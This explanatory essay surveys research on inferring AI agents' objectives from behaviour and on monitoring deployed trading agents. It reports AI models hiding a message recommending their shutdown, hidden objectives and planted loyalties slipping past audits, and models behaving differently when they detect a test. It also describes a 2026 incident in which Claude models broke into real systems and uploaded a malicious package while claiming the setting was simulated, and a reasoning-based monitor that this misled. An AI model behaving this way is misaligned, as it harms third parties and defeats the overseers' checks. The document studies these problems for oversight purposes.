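Recognising that a trader wants profit is like recovering a motivation. Judging whether she would break a rule to get it, which is often what a monitor most needs to know, is closer to recovering a moral stance. The experiment doesn't show that either kind of label would predict a character's choices in a different game, because the researchers compared labels with the original prompts, not with later behaviour.

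### Looking at an agent's map

A wrong move can come from a wrong belief as well as from an unusual objective. In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) tried to separate the two by examining an agent's internal representations. They asked GPT-OSS-20B, an OpenAI model with public weights, to move through mazes to a goal square, and showed it the whole maze at every step.

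The model behaved as if it were pursuing the goal. It chose worse moves in larger and more complicated mazes, but rotating or mirroring a maze made no significant difference. When a locked door blocked its way, it fetched a key, and it reached the goal in every such trial.

Then the researchers removed the door, so the key was useless. The model still picked up the key in 17% of trials, and 75% of its wrong moves were towards it. An observer who fitted a reward function to these moves would probably conclude that the model valued keys. Arghal and colleagues suggest that the model had learned to associate keys with progress in games. It is hard to tell from the moves alone whether the model would also go out of its way for a coin or a sword.

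A probe, a small network trained to read another network's internal activity, predicted whether the model represented each square of the maze as a wall, an open space, the goal or its own position. It was right about 70 to 75% of the time. The maps built from its predictions usually placed the goal within two squares of its true position but missed many walls.

On average, 57.9% of the moves that were wrong in the real maze were right on the model's decoded map. A purely behavioural test would count all of these as failures to pursue the goal, but many may have been sensible moves based on a map that was inaccurate even though the model was shown the whole maze. If so, an observer who assumed that the model saw the maze correctly would misread those moves.

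This evidence has weaknesses. There are only four possible moves, so some wrong moves will match an inaccurate map by chance. Overall, the model's moves fitted the real maze (about 87%) slightly better than the decoded map (82.5%). When the researchers directly altered the model's internal activity, its choices changed only if they altered every layer at once. The probe found information about the maze inside the model, but it's not clear that the model used it to choose its moves.

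### Do language models act on their preferences?

Predicting an agent's behaviour from its objective also requires that the agent act on the same objective in different tasks. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) asked seven language models to choose between pairs of outcomes involving religions, animals, countries or policies. It fitted a utility function to some of the choices and used it to predict the rest. The predictions were right 94.4% of the time on average, and at least 88.9% of the time for every combination of model and topic.

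That is an excellent fit by the standards of revealed preference. But the study also used the rankings in behavioural experiments, and it reports a "utility-behavior gap", in which the preferences failed to work as incentives. Testing the utility function only on more pairwise choices would not have revealed this.

The UK AI Security Institute approached the same problem by changing the circumstances. In *Propensity Inference*, Järviniemi, Makins and colleagues (2026) placed 23 language models in 11 simulated workplaces where the models could act against people's wishes, for example by hiding a message that recommended discontinuing the AI. They varied 12 features of the situation independently across more than 600,000 samples.

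Counting a model's bad actions in one setting isn't enough to predict its behaviour in another. A model that rarely interferes with its own shutdown might have little tendency to preserve itself, or it might just avoid interfering with procedures that people have set up. Both explanations fit the record, but they predict different behaviour when the threat to the model doesn't look like a shutdown. Changing whether interference could succeed would help to distinguish these explanations, because a model that was trying to preserve itself should interfere less when it couldn't succeed.

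Giving a model a goal, or a conflict between its goal and people's wishes, changed its behaviour in the expected direction in 92% of cases where there was a clear effect. Whether the bad action would achieve its purpose made little difference. Järviniemi and colleagues take this as some evidence against the idea that consequences strongly drive such behaviour. Inverse reinforcement learning and the theory of Bellot and colleagues both assume that agents choose actions for their expected results, so this would be a problem for both. But the clues about consequences were often subtle, and the models may have missed them.

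### An experiment that would decide it

None of these studies tests whether an objective inferred from trades in one market predicts trades in another. An experimenter could test this with simulated markets and agents whose objectives are known.

1. Build trading agents from several language models and learning algorithms. Give some of them the same objective but different beliefs about how other traders will react, and give others different objectives that lead to the same trades in the first market.
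2. Give an observer only the transaction record and market data from the first market. The observer infers each agent's objective and writes down forecasts for several new markets before any agent trades there.
3. Run the agents in the new markets. Change one feature at a time, such as the fee, the time orders take to trade, or the presence of fast traders.
4. Compare the observer's forecasts with a list of each agent's habits, with the simple assumption that every agent wants profit, and with forecasts by somebody who has read the agents' instructions.

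The inferred objectives add predictive value if the observer's forecasts in the new markets are more accurate than forecasts based on the list of habits. The observer's forecasts should also be more accurate than forecasts that assume every agent wants profit, because most trading agents do, and an observer could forecast well on that assumption without inferring anything from the record.

Some agents should be impossible to tell apart in the first market. For example, two agents might both seek profit, but one might also be instructed never to spoof, which means placing an order it plans to cancel. Without fast traders to fool, neither has a reason to spoof, and their records could be identical. When fast traders arrive, only the agent without the instruction starts to spoof.

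The best forecast for each of these agents is a 50% chance of spoofing. A standard way to score forecasts is to square the difference between the forecast and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the agent spoofs and 0 if it doesn't. An observer who forecasts 50% for both agents gets an average score of 0.25. One who sees two clean records and forecasts 10% for both gets (0.01 + 0.81) ÷ 2 = 0.41, which is worse. Including such pairs would show whether the observer knows the limits of the record.

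The choice of markets matters too. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Villin, Freihaut and colleagues, 2026) presents a method for choosing the conditions in which to watch an agent. The method first tries each available condition in turn, then repeatedly picks the one that should reveal most about the parts of the reward that are still uncertain. In the paper's experiments, this produced equally transferable rewards from as little as a fifth of the demonstrations. An outside observer can't set the conditions in a real market, so the experiment should measure forecast accuracy separately for cases where the observer chooses the conditions and cases where he can't.

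*Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (2026) uses a similar design for beliefs. The researchers infer a single belief from some of a language model's responses, such as its probability estimates, and use it to predict the model's decisions. They then repeat the test on types of instruction and subject areas they left out when fitting their method. A trading version would hold out whole markets and whole language models, since Starace and Soule's networks did much worse on models they weren't trained on.

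Even a good result might not carry over to real markets if the agents can tell they are in a simulation. Järviniemi and colleagues found that some models said they were being tested, and warned that this may make the results less applicable to ordinary use. An experimenter could check by letting some of the same agents trade small sums on a real exchange and comparing the accuracy of the forecasts there with their accuracy in the simulation.

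## Monitoring deployed AI agents without access to their weights

harbourfrontquant's *How Effective Are LLM Trading Agents?* reports that some brokers, including Robinhood, now let customers trade through AI agents. An experimenter who gives agents known objectives can check an observer's forecasts against those objectives. Someone monitoring other people's agents usually doesn't know what the agents' objectives are and has to start from whatever records the agents leave.

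### Records that AI agents leave

| Who holds the record | What it shows | Who else can read it | What it usually lacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Broker | A customer's orders and trades through that broker | Regulators | The customer's trading elsewhere, and the agent's instructions unless the broker runs the agent |
| Exchange | Every order, change, cancellation and trade on that market | Regulators; the public sees prices and quantities without names | Trading on other markets |
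| Payment firm | Who paid whom, how much and when | Regulators and police, on request | What the user asked for, and which offers the agent turned down |
| Public blockchain | Completed transactions from each address | Anyone | Who owns the address, and what the agent does elsewhere |

These records also omit most decisions to do nothing. In *What LLM Trading Agents Actually Do in Production*, Barton, Constantakis and colleagues (2026) describe two trading systems they built and ran. In one, DX Terminal Pro, users put real money into 3,505 accounts on a public blockchain, and a language model managed each account for 21 days in early 2026. About every five minutes, the model had to buy, sell or do nothing. The system called the model 7.5 million times, but only about 300,000 actions reached the blockchain, about one for every 25 calls.

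An outsider who didn't know about the five-minute schedule couldn't tell a decision to hold from a pause in the software, and the noisy-choice model needs that distinction to estimate an agent's preferences.

### When accounts and agents don't match

When two agents share an account, its purchases can look inconsistent. The contradictory purchases of rice and beans in the earlier example would make sense if one agent liked rice and the other liked beans. An observer who assumes the account belongs to a single trader would wrongly conclude that the trader has no stable preferences.

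One agent that uses several accounts causes the opposite problem, because a broker may see a bet but not its hedge. The agent could also trade with itself through two accounts. A rule that flags trades with the same account on both sides would miss this.

The customer identifier in the Consolidated Audit Trail links a customer's accounts at different brokers, but it doesn't identify the software trading in them. Three agents run by one customer share a single identifier, and a model used by 1,000 customers appears under 1,000 different ones.

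On 1 March 2026, 1,544 of the 3,454 active accounts in DX Terminal Pro bought the same token within an hour. All the accounts ran the same model and got their prompts from the same system, so they may have reacted in the same way. The blockchain doesn't record which accounts share a model, so somebody reading it could see the purchases as an organised attempt to push up the price.

### Trading contests with known instructions

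In a few public contests, outsiders know the agents' task and can see their trades, so they can check the objectives they infer against the task. Nof1's *Exploring the Limits of Large Language Models as Quant Traders* describes Alpha Arena, in which six language models, working from the same prompt, each received $10,000 to trade without human help. They traded perpetuals, which are futures contracts with no expiry date, on the blockchain exchange Hyperliquid from 18 October to 3 November 2025. According to AI World, their goal was the highest risk-adjusted return, meaning profit relative to the risk taken, and anyone could trace their decisions and trades.

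The balances below come from ForkLog's *Four Out of Six AI Models Suffer Losses in Trading Tournament*. The observations come from ForkLog, Protos' *LLM crypto trading contest finds LLMs can’t trade crypto* and a report Blockworks published during the contest.

| Model | Final balance | What observers noticed |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 Max | $12,231 | At one point, a single bet on ether with leverage of 20 |
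| DeepSeek V3.1 | $10,489 | Led the contest for a time |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | $5,799 | Rarely bet on a price fall |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | $5,445 | Bet on falls more than most; looked like the worst trader early on |
| Grok 4 | $4,208 | Bet on falls more than most |
| GPT-5 | $4,126 | Bet on falls more than most |

Blockworks called Qwen "arguably the most degenerate of all", traders' slang for a reckless gambler. Qwen's only open position was $42,720 of ether, bought at about $4,030 with leverage of 20, which means the position was worth 20 times the money backing it. But Qwen also planned to sell if the price was below $3,900 at the end of a four-hour period. A fall to that level would have cost it about $1,380 ($42,720 × 130 ÷ 4,030), or 14% of its starting money. That is a large bet, but much less reckless than the leverage suggests. A list of completed trades would have shown the purchase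 but not the plan to sell.

Qwen and Claude had the same prompt, but somebody who saw only their trades might have wrongly concluded that Qwen's instructions encouraged risk and that Claude's discouraged betting on price falls. Nof1 found that the models differed in how much risk they took, how large their positions were and how long they held them, and that small changes to the prompt affected their behaviour. An observer could therefore describe each model's trading style correctly and still be wrong about the reason for it.

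Judgements of skill were also unreliable. Blockworks wrote that early results might suggest Gemini was by far the worst at trading crypto, but Gemini finished ahead of Grok and GPT-5. The final order of the four losing models probably means little, since they ended within $1,700 of each other, and Barton and colleagues found in their own tests that identical prompt templates could produce results about $3,500 apart.

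*Prediction Arena* (2026) gave six models $10,000 each in real money to bet on future events through Kalshi, a prediction market, from 12 January to 9 March 2026. A version of Grok 4 made 424 trades and lost 20.0%, and Claude Opus 4.5 made 886 and lost 25.9%. An observer who assumed that both were good at pursuing their objectives would have to conclude that their objective was something other than making money, perhaps trading itself. Kalshi also often rejected the models' orders because nobody would trade at their price, so the completed trades don't show everything the models tried to do.

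### What the surrounding software decides

A language model that trades is part of a larger system. *The Control Layer Behind Rule-Following Agents Trading Across Market Conditions* (2026) distinguishes the model's behaviour from the discipline that designers build into the software around it. An outsider sees the trades that result from both.

DXAP, the other system that Barton and colleagues ran, shows how misleading this can be. Since June 2026, its users have created agents that trade perpetual futures, mostly with pretend money at live prices. The operators logged the users' settings and instructions, the information each agent saw and every trade, so they can check explanations that an outsider could only guess at.

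The operators' log suggests that the agents' leverage reflected their users' choices. Users set a risk slider from 1 to 5, and each step added about 0.4 to an agent's leverage. If a user's written strategy named a figure, the agent's leverage followed it closely. An outsider who saw only that the agents' median leverage was 5 in both calm and volatile markets might infer that the agents didn't care about risk.

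The agents also seemed to favor shares and tokens whose price had just moved sharply or which were trading heavily. Each agent saw a list of the top three gainers, the top three losers and the three assets with the highest volume. These nine assets accounted for 46.5% of the positions the agents opened, compared with 8.9% if they had chosen at random. Agents picked the third-ranked gainer about 1.75 times as often as the fourth, which wasn't on the list but was otherwise much the same. A reward function fitted to these trades would partly reflect the designers' choice to list three gainers instead of four.

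A careful outsider might find the sudden drop in purchases between third and fourth place by comparing the trades with public prices. Nothing in the market changes abruptly there, so the drop would suggest that the agents were reading a list. But the outsider would first have to think of the right ranking.

One agent opened 31 of its 32 positions under a strategy its user had deleted, and was still citing the deleted text three weeks later. An observer would have inferred from its trades what the user used to want.

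### Levels of access

How much an investigator can learn depends on what they can access. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (Dehghantanha and Homayoun, 2026) describes a hypothetical financial firm whose AI assistant starts steering clients towards a fraudulent product and eventually makes an unauthorised transaction. The cause could be tampered training data, a false document in the firm's database, a malicious instruction hidden in something the assistant read, a model update, or weak controls on transactions. The first row of the table adds an observer with less access than any of the paper's three investigators.

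| Investigator | Evidence | What the investigator can establish |
|---|---|---|
| Outsider with the transaction record | Payments and trades | That the transaction took place, and perhaps that many clients bought the same product |
| Regulator with black-box access | The assistant's inputs and outputs, and answers to new questions | How the assistant behaves, with low confidence about why |
| Firm that deployed the assistant (grey-box) | Prompts, logs, documents and a list of the assistant's actions | Whether a false document or hidden instruction preceded the change |
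| Company that made the model (white-box) | Weights and training data | Whether tampered training data could have caused the behaviour |

The outsider in the first row can't question the assistant as a regulator can. To learn what it recommends about an investment it has never discussed, the outsider has to wait until a client happens to ask.

More technical access isn't always more useful. A firm could find a false document in its own files without seeing the model's weights, but a company that has the weights and not those files would miss it. Querying the model can also mislead, because the company may have updated it since the incident. A regulator could then spend weeks testing a different model from the one that caused the harm.

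Outsiders can often only send queries, and developers decide whether to allow even that, according to *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026).

### Searching for a planted objective

In 2025 Samuel Marks and colleagues tested whether auditors could find an objective deliberately hidden in a language model. They trained the model to hold 52 false beliefs about reward models, which are programs that score a language model's answers during training. One was that reward models prefer recipes that contain chocolate, even when it is inappropriate. The language model learned to write what it believed reward models would like. The researchers then trained it to hide this objective, as *Diff Mining* (2026) describes.

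Four teams investigated the model without knowing its objective. The three teams with its weights and training data found the objective, while the fourth, which could only query the model, did not. Because the successful teams had both the weights and the training data, the result doesn't show that the weights made the difference. It is still often taken as evidence for the value of looking inside a model.

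In *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, Lamerton and Roger (2026) note that tools for reading a model's internal activity could recover the objective in that experiment, while direct questioning never worked under realistic conditions. In their own tests, they planted a loyalty to a particular politician in several models, and query-based audits mostly missed it.

### Audits with and without internal access in 2026

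Larger comparisons in 2026 gave weaker evidence that internal access helps. For *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) built 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattery or opposition to AI regulation. An AI investigator examined each model 16 times with each set of tools. It then made ten guesses at the hidden behaviour and succeeded if any was right.

The investigator succeeded 35.5% of the time using only ordinary conversation. The best tool raised this to 58.0% without access to the target model's internals. It used another AI model to write many varied openings, which the target continued as plain text instead of answering as an assistant. The tools that used the target's internal activity all did worse, and one meant to make the target more honest reduced success to 22.3%.

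The best tool succeeded more than 80% of the time when the researchers had planted the behaviour by training a model on documents describing it. The tool helped much less with models that had learned from examples of the behaviour, which is closer to how a trading program learns from experience. The results also depended on the investigator, a small model called Claude Haiku 4.5, which sometimes had useful evidence but failed to draw the right conclusion from it.

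In *Pando*, Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues (2026) studied a task closer to reading a transaction record. They trained 720 small models to make yes-or-no decisions, such as whether to buy a car, using a hidden rule. Each case had ten features, such as price and colour, and the rule used one to four of them. An investigator saw ten of a model's decisions and had to predict others.

Some models explained their decisions truthfully, some gave no explanation and some gave a false one. When the explanations were true, asking for them worked at least as well as any internal tool. When they were false or missing, the best kind of internal tool improved accuracy by 3 to 5 percentage points. Several other internal tools gave no reliable benefit.

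Zhong and colleagues also prove a limit on what an internal tool can add. Let I be the information that its output provides about the model's next decision, beyond what the investigator already knows from past decisions, the explanation and the new case. If I is measured in nats (one nat is about 1.44 bits), then

gain in best possible accuracy ≤ √(I ÷ 2).

If a truthful explanation gives the whole rule, I is zero and the tool can't help. If I is 0.005, the gain is at most √0.0025 = 0.05, or 5 percentage points. Internal access is therefore most useful when the agent's explanation is missing or false.

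*How to train your model organism* (2026) found that the benefit of internal methods also depends on what the auditor is looking for. Three such methods helped uncover planted racial biases, but one of them made planted age biases harder to find. All these experiments used planted behaviours, and *Would this change your answer?* (2026) cautions that the results may not carry over to behaviours that arise naturally.

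### Break-ins during a supposed simulation

In 2026, Anthropic investigated its Claude models after they broke into other organisations' computer systems during security tests. In each test, a model had to retrieve secret information from a target computer. The model was told in its prompt that it had no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left the connection open. In July, after reviewing 141,006 test runs, Anthropic disclosed three incidents. It later found a fourth.

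In the most serious incident, a model called Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, a public library of Python software. Fifteen outside systems installed it. One of them leaked its login details, and the model used these to enter a security company's database. The model was trying to finish its exercise, but an outsider who saw these actions would reasonably have called them an attack and would probably have guessed that the attacker wanted to steal data.

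The harder question was whether the model would have done the same if it had known the victims were real. Throughout the incident, it wrote that its surroundings were simulated. In July, Anthropic largely accepted this and described the incidents as closer to operational failures than to misaligned behaviour. In a longer September assessment, the company withdrew that judgement and said it should not have relied so heavily on the model's own account.

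In one test of the account, the investigators showed fresh copies of Mythos 5 the evidence from the incident, one piece at a time. The copies judged that 79% of it came from real systems. During the incident, the model had clearly judged that it was dealing with real systems for only about 1% of its actions. It could evidently recognise signs of the real internet, but had explained them away or ignored them.

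They also reran the incident from a point just before the model committed to uploading the package, adding evidence that the internet was real. The share of runs in which the model wrote that the target might be real rose from about 11% to 88%, but the share in which it carried on stayed at about 45%. If the model had acted mainly because it believed it was in a simulation, it should have stopped in many more runs.

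The model's belief did affect its actions when the evidence left no doubt. After the investigators added a line saying that the host was live on the public internet, the model never uploaded the package by its original route, although in 22% of runs it looked for a simulated way to do so. It seems to have been willing to risk real harm, but not to cause harm it couldn't deny. Anthropic describes the problem as biased reasoning combined with recklessness.

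In another incident, Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was a real company but assumed that the exercise allowed the attack. It became much less likely to continue when the investigators added clues that nobody had authorised the attack. In a different incident, an internal research model stopped after recognising the name of a real company, but when the investigators reran that moment, it stopped within ten actions only 5.5% of the time. Someone with only the original record would have greatly overestimated how reliably the model stops.

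No outside observer could have run these tests. Anthropic had the model's written reasoning, its weights and the ability to replay events, and still called its evidence from internal activity inconclusive. Anthropic also built a simulated copy of the Mythos 5 incident to test newer models, which took severely harmful actions about 30% of the time, compared with about 80% for Mythos 5. The newer models took these actions only after writing that their surroundings were simulated, which this time was true. The test therefore can't show what they would do to real victims.

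### Behavioural tests and their limits

Anthropic's most informative tests changed what the model saw and measured what it did next. Cherep, Singh and Maes (2026), in *Position*, argue that researchers should routinely study AI agents this way. They give the example of two negotiators who win the same discount, one by persuasion and the other by threats. Researchers can distinguish the two by how they negotiate, but not by the result.

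Let M be a measure of results, such as profit, and φ a property that an evaluator cares about, such as whether an agent deceives other traders. If two agents have the same M but different φ, the evaluator cannot determine φ from M alone. A behavioural test is a further measurement, B, that differs whenever φ does. The gap between Coscia's fill rates for large and small orders was close to such a test.

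Cherep and colleagues want researchers to vary an agent's surroundings as well as watch it. In earlier work, they altered prices, ratings and other cues on shopping websites while AI agents used them, and found that the agents were far more sensitive to these cues than people were. They regard the study of a model's internal workings as complementary, because researchers can use it to examine how the model produces a pattern found in behavioural tests.

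In *On the Limits of Behavioral Alignment*, Santos-Grueiro (2026) explains why such tests still can't guarantee that an agent has a particular objective. Suppose a firm tests a trading agent in a practice account. One version of the agent always keeps to its position limits, while another does so only if it sees signs of a test. Both versions produce the same results in every test that contains such signs, so the firm can't tell which one it has, however often it repeats the test. To show that such a model is possible, Santos-Grueiro trained a small language model to comply when the prompt openly signalled an evaluation and to behave differently otherwise.

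This argument is about what an evaluator can rule out, not how common such agents are. Santos-Grueiro accepts that tests can find violations and set limits on behaviour under the conditions they cover. A transaction record has an advantage over a test because it shows what an agent did with real money. But it covers only conditions that have already occurred, and an agent may know that exchanges keep records.

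### Four monitoring tasks

A monitor can ask for much less than a guarantee, and the evidence is better for some tasks than for others.

The evidence is strongest for detecting harmful acts. PyPI removed the malicious package within an hour without knowing that an AI model had uploaded it or what the model believed. When Anthropic later tested its monitors on the incidents, its live monitors, which can block an action, reliably caught the behaviour. A monitor designed to detect sabotage and recklessness in the models' written reasoning missed the Mythos 5 incident because the reasoning led it to classify the environment as simulated. Access to an agent's stated reasons can therefore make a monitor worse at recognising harm. The simulated spoofing studies also favour tests of conduct, although these tests can still raise false alerts and miss kinds of harm they don't list.

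A monitor can notice a change in an agent's behaviour if it looks at averages instead of single trades. Barton and colleagues gave models each trading situation three times and required them to trade. Claude Fable 5 changed its choice of asset or direction in 35% of situations, and two Qwen models did so in 90 to 95%. A single different trade is therefore weak evidence that an agent's objective has changed.

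Averages are also easy to misread, because all the trades on one day share the same market. Barton and colleagues found that treating each trade as independent made their margins of error about 2.5 times too small. Suppose an agent's average leverage rises from 5.0 to 5.2, and treating the trades as independent gives a margin of error of 0.1. Correcting by the same factor gives a margin of about 0.25, so the rise could be chance. Even a real change could come from a new setting, a model update or a different market, and the record isn't enough to tell which.

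Comparing an agent's conduct with its stated instructions works when the monitor has the instructions and they are specific. A monitor can easily check whether an agent told to keep its leverage below 3 did so. An instruction to seek good risk-adjusted returns is much harder to check, as the variety of trading in Alpha Arena shows. The monitor also needs to know which instruction takes priority. In DX Terminal Pro, a user's slider settings limited what the written strategy could do, but in DXAP, the written strategy often overrode the slider for how frequently to trade. An agent could therefore make the same trades in both systems and follow its instructions in only one. To make this comparison, a monitor needs the operator's logs but not the model's weights.

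The evidence doesn't support certifying an agent's objective from outside. If an agent has had 1,000 independent opportunities to break a rule and has never done so, a monitor can be 95% confident that it breaks the rule less than about 0.3% of the time, because at that rate the chance of 1,000 clean results is 0.997¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 5%. This bound is useful, but it applies only while conditions stay the same. Bellot and colleagues showed that even an unlimited record can reveal little about an agent's behaviour in new conditions, and Starace and Soule's networks were often wrong about the motives of unfamiliar models. Internal access doesn't yet make certification possible either, since auditors often failed to find planted behaviours and Anthropic remained uncertain about its own models.

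### Regulators in late 2026

Regulators' recent warnings are mostly about what AI agents might do to markets. In November 2026, Jonathan Hall, a member of the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee, warned that autonomous trading agents could collude, amplify price swings and threaten liquidity, meaning traders' willingness to keep buying and selling (Jakubowski (2026), in *Bank of England warns AI trading agents could amplify market stress*). A supervisor can look for all of these in prices and orders without certifying any agent's objectives.

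To trace the cause, however, the supervisor would need to know which accounts use the same model. If 1,000 accounts stop offering to buy in the same minute, their owners might have reached the same view separately, or one company might have updated its model that morning. The SEC's proposed takeover of the Consolidated Audit Trail wouldn't provide this information, because the data would stay largely the same.

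Regulators can ask a firm for its prompts and logs when they investigate it, but outsiders usually still need the developer's consent to examine the model itself. Anthropic has agreed to let METR, an independent evaluation group, investigate the break-ins, with access to transcripts and to employees who may share confidential information. The agreement initially runs for eight weeks, and both sides must agree to any extension.
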